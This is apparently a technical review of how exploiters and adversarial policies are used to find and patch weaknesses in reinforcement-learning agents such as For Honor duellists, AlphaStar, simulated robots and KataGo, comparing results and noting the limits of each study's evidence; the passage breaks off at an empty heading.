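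Training against a faster attacker doesn't necessarily produce a more robust agent. Casper and colleagues also trained agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, while adversaries altered the robot's actions. Some agents trained without adversaries, some with black-box adversaries, and some with white-box adversaries that read the agent's actions and internal activity. The team trained 50 agents of each type, kept the best 25, and tested them without adversaries under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. Agents trained with white-box adversaries coped better with these changes than agents trained alone (p = 0.036), but the team found no sign that they coped better than agents trained with black-box adversaries.

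An earlier version of the paper, which used a different learning algorithm, reported more favorable results. The average HalfCheetah reward was 1,019 after white-box training and 914 after black-box training, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.111). The difference was clearer for Hopper, a one-legged robot, at 716 against 645 (p = 0.009). The later version describes whether white-box adversaries improve robustness as an open question. Neither result is very informative for a league, because these robots have no opponent and the test involves changing their physics, not searching for new ways to beat them.

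### Learning when to distrust the estimate

Casper and colleagues feed readings from the victim's network into the football adversary's network at two points, one of them the last layer. That layer computes weighted sums, so it can turn the victim's value estimate into the adversary's own prediction by giving it a weight of −1, since each player's value in a zero-sum game is the negative of the other's.

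The adversary can then correct this prediction where it is wrong. Suppose the victim's estimate is 0.9 in a blind spot where the adversary always wins. The copied prediction is −0.9 but the true value is +1, so training raises the prediction by 1.9 in such positions. The adversary's network also receives the position as input, so it can learn where the estimate fails and keep using it elsewhere.

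This adversary's goal stays the same throughout. In the earlier example with two routes, the blind spot is worth 1 to it and the ordinary advantage 0.2, however inaccurate the victim's estimate is. A minimax exploiter would still receive the penalties even if it learned to predict its wins there.

The adversary has to learn this distrust from experience, though. Until it has won from the blind spot, the copied prediction of −0.9 may discourage it from going there, perhaps more strongly than a minimax penalty of 0.009 per step would. Using the estimate as an input avoids permanently distorting the goal, but the adversary still has to find the blind spot. The football study doesn't report whether its white-box adversaries won from positions that the victims rated highly, so it doesn't show how well such an adversary overcomes a confident mistake in the victim's estimate.

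In a league, an opponent's internals are also less convenient as inputs than as rewards. A minimax exploiter uses the main agent's Q-values only to compute its reward, so it can play without them after training. An adversary that reads the main agent's network needs a new reading at every step of every game. If it joined the pool of opponents, the league would have to keep running the old frozen copy of the main agent to supply the readings. Those readings would describe the current main agent less and less accurately as that agent learned to beat the adversary.

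### Learning the victim's value from its rewards

Guo and colleagues assume that the adversary can't see the victim's observations, policy network or value estimate. It knows only the victim's rewards, which usually depend on visible events such as winning a game or destroying an enemy unit. The adversary tries to maximise

V_adversary − V_victim,

so it looks for moves that improve its own prospects and worsen the victim's. It learns both values as follows.

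1. The adversary plays a batch of games against the frozen victim and records its own observations and both players' rewards.
2. One network predicts the adversary's future rewards from those observations, and another predicts the victim's.
3. For each move, the program computes r + γV(o′) − V(o) for both players, where o and o′ are the adversary's observations before and after the move. The result shows how much better or worse the move turned out for that player than its network had predicted.
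4. The program makes a move more likely if it turned out better for the adversary than for the victim.
5. Each value network adjusts its prediction V(o) towards r + γV(o′), and the next batch begins.

The victim's value network can work from the adversary's observations because the frozen victim is part of the environment.

This network avoids the main weakness of the victim's own estimate, which is that it was learned from games against other opponents. If the adversary discovers a trap and the victim starts losing there, the network's prediction for the victim falls. But the network starts untrained, so it can't guide a new adversary early on as the minimax reward does. Training also took about 1.4 times as long as in the ordinary attack, where the adversary maximises only its own reward, because of the second network and the more complicated update.

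Subtracting the victim's value from the adversary's gains nothing in a strictly zero-sum game. Since V_victim = −V_adversary, the difference equals 2V_adversary, and doubling every value doesn't change which policy is best. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method for games in which both players can gain or lose at once, such as games that reward players for collecting resources.

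The adversary's largest gain over the ordinary attack came on a small StarCraft II map, where it won 98% of its games and the ordinary attack won 31%. In three of the four games between simulated robots, its average lead ranged from 8 to 24 percentage points. In the fourth, a wrestling game called Sumo Ants played by four-legged robots, it rarely won but learned to jump out of the ring without touching its opponent, which the rules count as a draw.

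The rewards explain why the adversary learned to do this. In Sumo, the winner receives +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and in a draw both players receive −1,000. An adversary that maximises its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss. If it instead maximises its reward minus the victim's, a win gives 2,000, a draw 0 and a loss −2,000, so it has reason to take an easy draw. The adversary avoided defeat in about 88% of its matches, but by exploiting a flaw in the rules rather than a weakness in the victim's play.

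Guo and colleagues also tested an adversary that tried only to lower the victim's value, not to raise its own. In StarCraft II, it never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners of the map, and an adversary that doesn't build up its own economy is too weak by the time it reaches the victim. When the adversary pursued both goals, giving the victim's value between one and four times the weight of its own made little difference.

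*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) considers a different setting, where an adversary distorts what an agent observes. It proves that, for a fixed agent policy, the agent's value under the worst distortions equals the adversary's best value with the sign reversed. The adversary can therefore use the agent's Q-function instead of training a second network to learn its own. This resembles the minimax reward, except that the Q-function describes how the agent does against the worst-case adversary.

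### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui and colleagues give the adversary an imitator of the victim as a substitute for the victim's policy network. The imitator learns from recorded games to make its behaviour harder for a second network to distinguish from the victim's. At each step, the imitator predicts the victim's next move, and the adversary receives this prediction along with the state of the game. As in Guo and colleagues' method, the adversary maximises its own reward minus the victim's.

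Imitation is harder because the adversary and the imitator train at the same time. As the adversary's play changes, the victim faces new situations, and the imitator has to learn how the victim behaves in them. Early on, the imitator also has few games to learn from. An enhanced version of the imitator is therefore also trained to choose moves that reduce the adversary's reward. This makes it a tougher opponent than the victim but a less faithful copy.

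The win rates below come from 1,000 games for each adversary in the same four robot games that Guo and colleagues used.

| Game | Ordinary attack | Second value network | Imitator | Enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The prediction helped most in Sumo Humans, where two humanoid robots try to knock each other over or out of the ring. In You Shall Not Pass, where one robot tries to stop another from running past, the standard imitator did worse than the second value network, and the enhanced imitator only matched that network. Both imitator methods drew most of their matches in Sumo Ants, as Guo and colleagues' adversary had.

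To test whether the adversaries used the predictions, Bui and colleagues removed the victim from the adversaries' own observations. In Sumo Humans, the adversary with the standard imitator still won 69% of its matches, while the one with a second value network fell from 36% to 1%. The predictions clearly contained useful information, but this may have included more than the victim's next move. The imitator still received the state of the game, so its predictions could reveal roughly where the victim was and what it was doing. In You Shall Not Pass, blinding made little difference to either method, which suggests that those adversaries hardly reacted to the victim.

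Bui and colleagues then retrained the victims against a mixture of their original opponents and the new adversaries. The next table gives the victims' win rates before and after retraining with the enhanced imitator's adversary.

| Game | Against that adversary | Against the original opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 10% → 91% | 71% → 87% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 33% → 88% | 62% → 72% |
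| Sumo Humans | 14% → 41% | 93% → 95% |
| Sumo Ants | 20% → 20% | 44% → 33% |

In three games, retraining improved the victims against both the adversary and their original opponent. In Sumo Ants, retraining didn't stop the adversary from forcing draws and made the victim worse against its original opponent. The victims had trained against the adversary, so their higher win rates against it don't show how they would do against a new one.

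Retraining experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that a victim becomes more robust when it trains against a stronger adversary. In StarCraft II, a victim trained against the ordinary attack won or drew 87% of its games against that attack, but only 4% against the stronger adversary, which had a second value network. A victim trained against the stronger adversary won or drew 89% of its games against it and 99% against the ordinary attack.

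### Choosing when to attack

An adversary with limited opportunities can use values to decide when to interfere. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of a poker player's legal actions instead of playing against it. If the adversary leaves only one action at a single decision, the player loses at least

ρ × [Q(best action) − Q(remaining action)],

where ρ is the probability of reaching that decision. Suppose a player faces a decision in 20% of hands, and its best action is worth 0.5 chips more than the one the adversary leaves. The interference then costs at least 0.1 chips per hand on average. An adversary that can interfere only a few times should start with decisions that are both common and costly.

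An exploiter can't delete its opponent's moves, but a similar calculation could show it where a mistake would harm the main agent most. A calculation based on the main agent's own Q-values would again miss its blind spots, where those values are wrong. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also focuses on critical states, where a poor move by the victim has an unusually large effect on the result. Its attacker sees the victim's observations but not the victim's network, and the method redesigns the attacker's reward during training.

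As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a comparison of the minimax reward with any of these alternatives in the same game. The most useful comparison would train two exploiters against the same frozen opponent, where one uses the opponent's value estimate as a reward and the other uses it as an input.

### Who has white-box access?

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods favour developers over attackers, because a developer can always read its own agent's network and can usually keep outsiders from doing so. The developer can therefore find weaknesses with less training than an attacker needs, and fix them first.

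This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the network, as KataGo's developer did, or if someone steals it. Even if the network stays private, an attacker may only need more time. The black-box football adversaries eventually reached the level the best white-box ones had reached after a tenth of the training. A developer can also slow attackers by limiting how many games they play against the agent.

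Attackers can also work with less information. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that training a stand-in for the victim requires at least a record of the victim's observations and actions. Bui and colleagues' imitator uses such records. Guo and colleagues need only the victim's rewards, and *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces those rewards with an estimate.

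Another option is to train against a different agent and hope that the strategy transfers. Guo and colleagues tested their StarCraft II adversary on an agent it hadn't trained against, and it avoided defeat in 92% of games, compared with 98% against its usual victim. Transfer was less reliable in You Shall Not Pass, where the figure fell from 89% to 60%.

The developer's advantage also depends on when the adversary needs access to its opponent's network. An adversary that reads the network during play is of little use to outsiders, because they can't give it that access. A minimax exploiter needs the main agent's network only during training, so anyone who obtains a trained exploiter can use it against the public version of the agent. A studio that trains such exploiters therefore has to protect them as carefully as the main agent, at least until it releases a version of the agent that can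 beat them.

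## Does the main agent end up stronger?

In For Honor, the main agent that trained with minimax exploiters beat the main agents from the other three leagues. This is the only direct test of whether the method improves the main agent, and it compares just one agent from each league. Results from StarCraft II suggest that ordinary exploiters can make a main agent much stronger, but that their variety matters as well as their number.

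### The For Honor duels

Bairamian and colleagues took the main agent from the best seed of each league and had every pair fight 1,000 duels. Each row of the table gives one main agent's win rates against the others, and the last column gives their average.

| Exploiters in the agent's league | Against vanilla | Against minimax | Against defensive | Against aggressive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
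| Minimax | 80.26% | – | 70.31% | 66.25% | 72.3% |
| Aggressive | 75.61% | 33.75% | 79.07% | – | 62.8% |
| Vanilla | – | 19.74% | 66.86% | 24.39% | 37.0% |
| Defensive | 33.14% | 29.69% | – | 20.93% | 27.9% |

The minimax main agent's lead is too large to be luck. Over 1,000 duels, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.5 percentage points, and the agent's narrowest victory is 16 points above 50%. The win rates have more than one decimal place, so there can't have been exactly 1,000 duels with a winner in each, but a small difference wouldn't matter here.

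Luck in training is harder to rule out. More duels between the same two agents wouldn't show how another training run would have turned out. If the type of exploiter made no difference, the minimax league would still produce the best of the four agents a quarter of the time. Duels between the agents from all three seeds of each league would have been much stronger evidence. Bairamian and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the best seed. In the minimax league, they can't have chosen it by the number of converged exploiters, because all three seeds produced 11.

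The four agents form a clear ranking with no cycles, but a single strength rating for each agent doesn't explain their win rates. The minimax main agent beat the vanilla one by about 4.1 to 1, and the vanilla one beat the defensive one by about 2 to 1. Under a standard rating system such as Elo, these odds multiply, so the minimax main agent should beat the defensive one by about 8.2 to 1, or 89% of the time, but it won only 70%. The strongest of the four agents therefore seems to handle the weakest one's fighting style relatively badly, and an opponent outside this group might cause it more trouble.

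Bairamian and colleagues call the minimax main agent "the most robust", but they tested it against only three rivals and didn't train a new exploiter against it. An agent that does well against its rivals can still be easy to exploit. In *VGC-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark based on competitive Pokémon battles, the highest-rated agents lost nearly every game to a newly trained exploiter.

A further test would be to have each main agent duel the other leagues' exploiters. These would be new to it, since it practised against its own league's exploiters. If the minimax main agent also beat the new ones, it would have learned something more general than how to counter its own training partners. The test would need no further training, because the exploiters already exist.

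### More exploiters, weaker main agent

A league that produces more exploiters doesn't always produce a stronger main agent. The defensive and aggressive leagues both reached nine converged exploiters on their best seeds, but the aggressive main agent won 79% of its duels against the defensive one. The vanilla league produced fewer exploiters, and its main agent still beat the defensive one 67% to 33%.

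The exploiters' fighting style may explain this. A penalty for every hit taken could make all the exploiters fight cautiously, giving the main agent little practice against other styles. Exploiters with a bonus for landing hits would attack more often, which may prepare the main agent better for most opponents. This is a guess, because Bairamian and colleagues don't describe how the exploiters fought.

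The minimax reward doesn't favour caution or aggression in advance, and the style it encourages can change with the main agent's value estimate. That could give the main agent more varied practice, but it could also narrow the practice because the reward favours weaknesses that the estimate already reflects.

### How exploiters affect the main agent's training

In all four leagues, the main agent learned only from the game's own reward. The exploiters still influenced what it learned, because they changed which opponents it faced and used computing time that it could have used.

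Suppose the For Honor pool has five older opponents that each win 10% of their duels against the main agent, and a new exploiter joins that wins 85%. Since the league picks opponents in proportion to their win rates, apart from a random 10%, the chance of drawing the exploiter is

0.9 × 85 / (5 × 10 + 85) + 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.58.

More than half of the main agent's duels are now against one opponent. This is useful if the exploiter has found a weakness that other opponents could also use. If its strategy works only in unusual circumstances, the main agent spends much of its time on a problem it may never meet again, and its play against others may get worse. The older opponents would then win more often and the league would pick them more, which corrects the problem only for opponents in the pool.

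The effect is stronger when several similar exploiters join the league at once. In the same example, three of them would take up about 79% of the duels. Han and colleagues observed this kind of problem in TStarBot-X, where they tried starting exploiters from the earlier exploiter with the best win rate against the main agent. When these exploiters trained too briefly before joining the league, several strong ones with similar strategies arrived in quick succession and caused a "sharp change" in the main agent's value.

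The For Honor league is less likely to have this problem because it adds one exploiter at a time and waits until the main agent can beat the whole pool. In a minimax league, a sudden change in the value estimate would also affect the next exploiter, which learns from that estimate.

Focusing on difficult opponents can have drawbacks even without exploiters. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, compared training equally against all past opponents with training more often against the hardest ones. Favouring the hardest opponents improved the drones' play against strong learned opponents but made them slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones.

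Exploiters also take up hardware. In For Honor, the exploiter used half of the game copies, so without it the main agent could have had twice as much practice. All four leagues divided the hardware the same way, so the duels compare types of exploiter but don't show whether using one was better than giving the main agent all the hardware.

The main agent may not end up stronger in some games. *GARIP* (2026) compared ways of running self-play on four board games. In one of them, plain self-play produced the hardest agent to exploit, which the paper attributes to the game having no rock-paper-scissors cycles.

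A faster exploiter makes better use of its share, because the main agent faces only opponents it already beats until the next exploiter is ready. In the earlier example, where the main agent adapts to each exploiter in one hour, cutting the exploiter's training from two hours to one means the main agent has an opponent it can't yet beat for 12 hours a day instead of eight. The minimax league may have produced a stronger main agent for this reason, even if its exploiters were individually no better than the others.

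### AlphaStar with and without exploiters

DeepMind's AlphaStar project includes the missing comparison with a league that has no exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues trained three leagues in a simplified StarCraft II with one race (Protoss) and one map. The first had only main agents, the second added main exploiters, and the third also added league exploiters.

| League | Main agents' rating | Performance of the whole league |
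|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Adding main exploiters, the type most similar to a minimax exploiter, brought a gain of 153 rating points. Under the approximate formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their ratings, a lead of that size means winning about 65% of games. Adding league exploiters brought another 131 points.

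The ratings come from games against a fixed group of test opponents. Some had learned particular strategies, such as an early attack with aircraft, in training without exploiters. The rest were 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from a full AlphaStar league. Testing against league exploiters may favour the third league, whose main agents had practised against that type of opponent. The group contained no main exploiters, so the gain from adding those is more convincing.

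The last column instead gives the expected result of a match between two leagues when each side chooses the best mixture of its players. Exploiters are among those players, so they can raise the score even if the main agents are no stronger. The rise from 6% to 62% is therefore weaker evidence of the main agents' strength than the ratings are.

These experiments stopped after 10 billion training steps. The limit probably applied to each learning agent separately. If so, the main agents had the same amount of training in all three leagues, and the exploiters used additional hardware. The comparison would then show that adding exploiters helps when the main agent's training isn't reduced, but not whether the main agent would have gained more from using that hardware itself.

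The limit also restricts the comparison to early training. An AlphaStar learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 10 billion steps take a little over two days, while the full run lasted 44 days. Main exploiters became less successful during the full run, so using them for two more weeks late in training might have helped much less than the first two days did.

### TStarBot-X's narrow league

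Copying AlphaStar's exploiters on less hardware didn't work well. Han and colleagues built a league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters for the Zerg race. Together, its learners processed data about 30 times more slowly than AlphaStar's. The main agent kept improving, but in several runs it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks. The whole league used only a few types of unit, so training against the exploiters did little to make the main agent learn anything else.

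Han and colleagues replaced these exploiters with a more varied group. They took a network that imitated human players and made six specialised versions of it, each trained further on games with a particular unit or strategy. One specialised in Mutalisks, a flying unit, for example, and another in attacking early with workers. Some exploiters started from these versions. Many also continued from earlier exploiters that could win 20% to 50% of their games against the main agent.

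Han and colleagues compared the two designs in week-long runs on the same total hardware. In both, the main agent had 32 of the 96 training GPUs. The original design divided the other 64 among four exploiters and the new one among eight, so each new exploiter had half as many GPUs. The new league as a whole performed only slightly better than the original, but its main agents were clearly stronger than the original's when the two groups were compared separately.

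This is the opposite of what we would expect from the number of strong exploiters alone. Each new exploiter had less computing power, but together they used more kinds of unit, and the main agent benefited. The result doesn't completely isolate the effect of variety, because the specialised networks also added knowledge from human games. The For Honor leagues used no human games, so their exploiters had to discover different strategies on their own.

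Han and colleagues also added a penalty that kept each agent's play close to that of its own version from about 12 hours earlier, instead of relying only on the original imitation network. This improved the agents much more than the varied exploiters had. A main agent may therefore be limited by how it learns rather than by which opponents it plays, in which case faster exploiters would add little.

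### ROA-Star's exploiters with goals

In 2023, another Tencent team rebuilt the AlphaStar league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The team reasoned that searching among all possible strategies becomes too difficult once the main agent is strong. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gives most exploiters a particular strategy to follow (*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*).

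The strategies come from 193 examples of human play, each of which lists the buildings and units a player made. Exploiters receive them in two ways:

- Half of the exploiters take strategies that the main agent carries out poorly. They start from a network that imitates human players and earn rewards for following the strategy in the right order. These exploiters look for plans that the main agent hasn't explored.
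- Another 30% take strategies with which the main agent already wins often. They start from a copy of the main agent and try to execute the strategy better than it does.

The remaining 20% are ordinary exploiters without a goal. Each exploiter keeps its strategy until its next reset, so it has time to become good at that strategy.

ROA-Star also changes the agents themselves by adding opponent modelling. StarCraft hides most of what the opponent is doing, so an additional network infers the opponent's strategy from the units the agent has seen. The agents earn a reward when their scouting makes these predictions more accurate.

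To separate the effects of the two changes, the team trained five versions of the league for five days each on the same hardware. It then recorded each final main agent's lowest win rate against any other version's main agent.

| League | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With randomly chosen goals for exploiters | 12% |
| With opponent modelling only | 19% |
| With selected goals for exploiters | 21% |
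| With selected goals and opponent modelling (ROA-Star) | 50% |

Changing only the exploiters raised the worst result from 6% to 21%. Even random goals doubled it, which again suggests variety helps. But opponent modelling alone did almost as well as the selected goals, and most of the improvement appeared only when the team combined the two. An agent can benefit more from varied opponents if it can recognise which strategy it is facing.

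After ten days, the team compared the full ROA-Star league with the rebuilt AlphaStar league. This time the opponents included all the exploiters as well as the main agents from both leagues.

| Measure | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Diversity score of the exploiters | 0.002 | 0.229 |

The rebuilt AlphaStar agent won 70% of its games on average but almost never beat its hardest opponent. The For Honor results don't rule out a similar weakness, because the main agents faced only three opponents from outside their leagues. The diversity score compares the units and technologies that different exploiters used, and is close to 0 when many of them play alike. A similar score based on the attacks and dodges that For Honor exploiters use would help show whether minimax exploiters find different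 weaknesses or variations of the same one.

The ROA-Star results have some of the same limits as the For Honor duels. The team apparently trained each league only once, and the opponents came from the leagues being compared. The team also tested its agent, after 50 days of training, against three professional players. Each played 20 games and could study recordings between games. The agent did better than the players at first, but its win rate fell as they tried new strategies. Overall, it won 10 games against each of two players and 12 against the third.

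ROA-Star's goals and the minimax reward could complement each other, since a goal sets which strategy an exploiter tries and the minimax reward gives earlier feedback on how well it is working. The feedback might sometimes discourage the exploiter from a strategy that the main agent wrongly rates as harmless. No one appears to have tried the combination.

### Newer league comparisons

No one seems to have published a two-player league study in 2025 or 2026 that removes the exploiters and measures the effect on the main agent. The closest recent comparison, *Learning to Contest* (2026), uses a different kind of game, in which a group of agents learns to share a resource fairly when one participant may try to take more than its share. It compares training against a fixed adversary that always claims the resource with training against a growing pool of learned exploiters.

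The study then measured each group's exploitability. On a scale where an unprotected group scores 6, the groups that trained with the pool scored between 1.20 and 1.51, depending on how damaging conflicts over the resource were. The groups that trained against the fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24. Learned exploiters therefore made these agents harder to exploit than the fixed adversary did. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of exploiters from that of having many different opponents, and a league containing only the main agent's past versions would also provide some variety.

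## Does training against exploiters remove weaknesses or leave others open?

In simulated-robot contests and in Go, agents that trained against an exploiter learned to beat it, but a newly trained exploiter then found another way to win. Adding rounds or opponents often made it harder, but not impossible, for the next exploiter to win. The For Honor league shows a similar pattern, because each of its exploiters starts from scratch against a main agent that has learned to beat all the earlier ones.

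### Testing with a new adversary

An agent's win rate against its old exploiters is weak evidence of its robustness, because the agent has trained against them. A stricter test has four steps.

1. Finish training the agent and freeze it.
2. Train a new adversary against the frozen copy.
3. Record how often the adversary wins and how much training it needed.
4. Check how the agent plays against ordinary opponents, in case it lost general skill while learning to defend itself.

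The amount of training an adversary needs matters because a developer may be satisfied with an agent that takes a great deal of computing to beat. Tseng and colleagues define an agent's robustness as the least computing needed to produce an adversary with a chosen win rate, provided the adversary uses no more computing per move than its victim. They often express this as a share of the computing used to train the victim. The share can't exceed 100% for a 50% win rate, because repeating the victim's training would produce an equal opponent.

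A single adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on exploitability. The amount of training the adversary needed is only an upper bound on the amount an attack requires, because a better method might learn faster.

An exploiter's failure is therefore hard to interpret. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against their own version of AlphaZero in chess. It beat the agent after 50,000 training updates but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. The agent was still far from perfect, since even with search it couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above difficulty level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it never won a game by chance, which left it with nothing to learn from.

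The minimax reward addresses this problem by giving an exploiter feedback before its first win, so it might make some of these tests more informative. It would have been less useful in the same study's Go experiment, where the exploiter took advantage of the way computers score unfinished fights at the end of a game. In the example that Timbers and colleagues describe, AlphaZero predicted that it would win until the game was over, so the minimax reward would have penalised the exploiter throughout a game that the exploiter won.

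### Retraining simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

The clearest results come from the game You Shall Not Pass, in which a blocker tries to stop a runner. The adversary playing the blocker never stood up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary won about 87% of games, whereas a normal blocker won 48%. A runner that received no information about the adversary's position won 99% of the time, so the adversary's success depended on the runner seeing it.

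Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner either against the adversary alone or against a random mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker. Both methods cut the old adversary's win rate to around 10%. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training on the mixture reduced this loss, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

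New adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the old one had against the original. They also beat the original runner, but they won by lying on the ground and tripping their opponent. The retraining seems to have stopped the runner from being confused by strange postures, but left a weakness that an adversary could exploit only through physical contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a reason to try more rounds with more varied opponents.

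The retraining would have looked successful without the second attack. Bui and colleagues' later retraining experiments in the same games did not include one.

### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against more opponents would make an agent harder to exploit. They trained a main agent against up to 80 opponents at once, which all learned by the same method and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a fixed main agent and improving the main agent against all the fixed opponents.

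The experiments used two simple games, with five main agents trained for each setting. Three new adversaries trained against each main agent for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the main agent had trained.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to outperform agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform agents trained with 80 opponents. Each of those 80 opponents trained for as long as the main agent did, so the added protection required far more training.

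| Training | Total steps for all agents | Steps a new adversary needed | Adversary's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 25 million | under 15 million | under 60% |
| 80 opponents | about 2 billion | under 30 million | under 1.5% |

The shares are rough estimates from the step counts. The attacker's work almost doubled, while the defender's grew 81-fold. Czempin and Gleave argue that this increase is often practical for a defender, because the opponents can train in parallel and a developer may be able to limit how many games an attacker plays.

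In longer runs, the adversaries eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, but their average score against the self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect this drop occurred because adversary training was less stable against the self-play agents, some of which were easy to beat and others hard, rather than because self-play is the better defence. A test should use the best saved version of the adversary, since that is the version a real attacker would keep.

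In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other must infer it by watching. Adversaries could fool the watching player only after the researchers added a channel for messages that have no effect on the game. Training against just two opponents made this player clearly more robust, and training against 16 was no better. New adversaries then needed at least as much training as the main agent, and with twice as much they gained only a small advantage. Ordinary play doesn't seem to have got worse, since the final training scores of the versions differed by less than 3%.

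Czempin and Gleave think the difference between the games comes from the number of distinct strategies, of which Simple Push has only a handful. If they are right, the number of exploiters a league needs depends on how many distinct strategies the game has. We can't infer how many For Honor has from its 36 actions, because many combinations of actions may amount to the same strategy.

### Hardening KataGo

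Go is the hardest test so far, because the agents are superhuman in ordinary play and the developers knew which attack they had to stop. In the original attack, the adversary let KataGo form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

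The hardened networks defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries still beat them. One, trained against the December 2023 network, won without using a ring of stones. It induced KataGo to give away two stones as if it could capture in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made that capture illegal.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack to its training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other adversary had lost all 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which beat the May network in 75% of games.

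Tseng and colleagues also built their own defence, starting from the original, unprotected KataGo network. For nine rounds, they alternated between training the network against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved network. In each round, 18% of the network's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

| Hardened network | New adversary's method | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of the network's |
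|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |

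The shares include the training of any earlier adversary from which the new one started. The additional training could take much less compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 GPU-days on top of its predecessor's training, about 0.7% of what KataGo had used.

After each of the nine rounds, the network, using 256 visits per move, won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained with. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. The rings in the new attacks differed from the old ones in size, position and surroundings. These differences hardly matter to a human, and an amateur can defend against all the attacks almost every time. The network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle.

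The defence helped when the network used more search. The separate adversary in the last row won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But at low search, the nine rounds offered little protection. This adversary was winning over 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the unprotected network.

The two defences affected ordinary play differently. Tseng and colleagues' hardened network lost 66% of its games to the unprotected network it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits. KataGo's official networks continued to get stronger, probably in part because far fewer of their training games involved rings. A third defence, Tseng and colleagues' change of network type, didn't use exploiters. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the new program, but after further training it won 78%, even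 at 65,536 visits.

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. An exploiter that found the same weaknesses with half the computing would therefore allow 1.9 times as many rounds for the same total. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might fully protect a Go program, but they don't know how many that would take. The minimax reward might not produce a faster exploiter, because it relies on the opponent's value estimate, and KataGo is wrongly confident in ring positions.

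### Repeated rounds in a smaller game

Exploiter training also reduced a weakness without eliminating it in a much simpler game, repeated matching pennies, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. A player who always chooses at random has an exploitability of 0.

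Lee and colleagues' main agent is a learning rule that adjusts a player's policy after every 20-round match. In each of six stages, they froze the rule, trained an exploiter against it, and then trained the rule further against a mix of opponents that included the exploiters. The rule's exploitability fell 62%, from 0.376 to 0.144.

The exploiters had a large advantage because they could see the player's current policy before choosing their own. The result is only loosely comparable with the others, since the player kept learning during the test, whereas the robots and Go programs were frozen. Even so, the player was still somewhat exploitable after six stages in a game with only two actions. The final rule beat every opponent it met in a tournament of learning methods, so this was again a player with a winning record that could still be exploited.

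### What the For Honor league already shows

No one appears to have published a test of a finished main agent from a minimax league against a new adversary. The For Honor league does run a version of this test during training, each time a new exploiter starts.

In each 24-hour minimax run, ten of the 11 converged exploiters beat a main agent that had already learned to beat every earlier exploiter. In the longer run, the sixteenth exploiter still beat the main agent.

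The main agent therefore remained exploitable after many rounds, much like KataGo. It may have become harder to exploit, since later generations took much longer, but those times include how long the main agent took to catch up. Timing the exploiters separately would show how robustness changed from one generation to the next, and any studio running such a league could easily do this.

Even with separate times, the league would test the main agent only against exploiters that use the minimax reward. The agent could become very hard for them to beat and still have weaknesses that the reward steers them away from. Exploiters trained on the game's own reward would generally be slower, but they might find those weaknesses first.

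### The missing experiment

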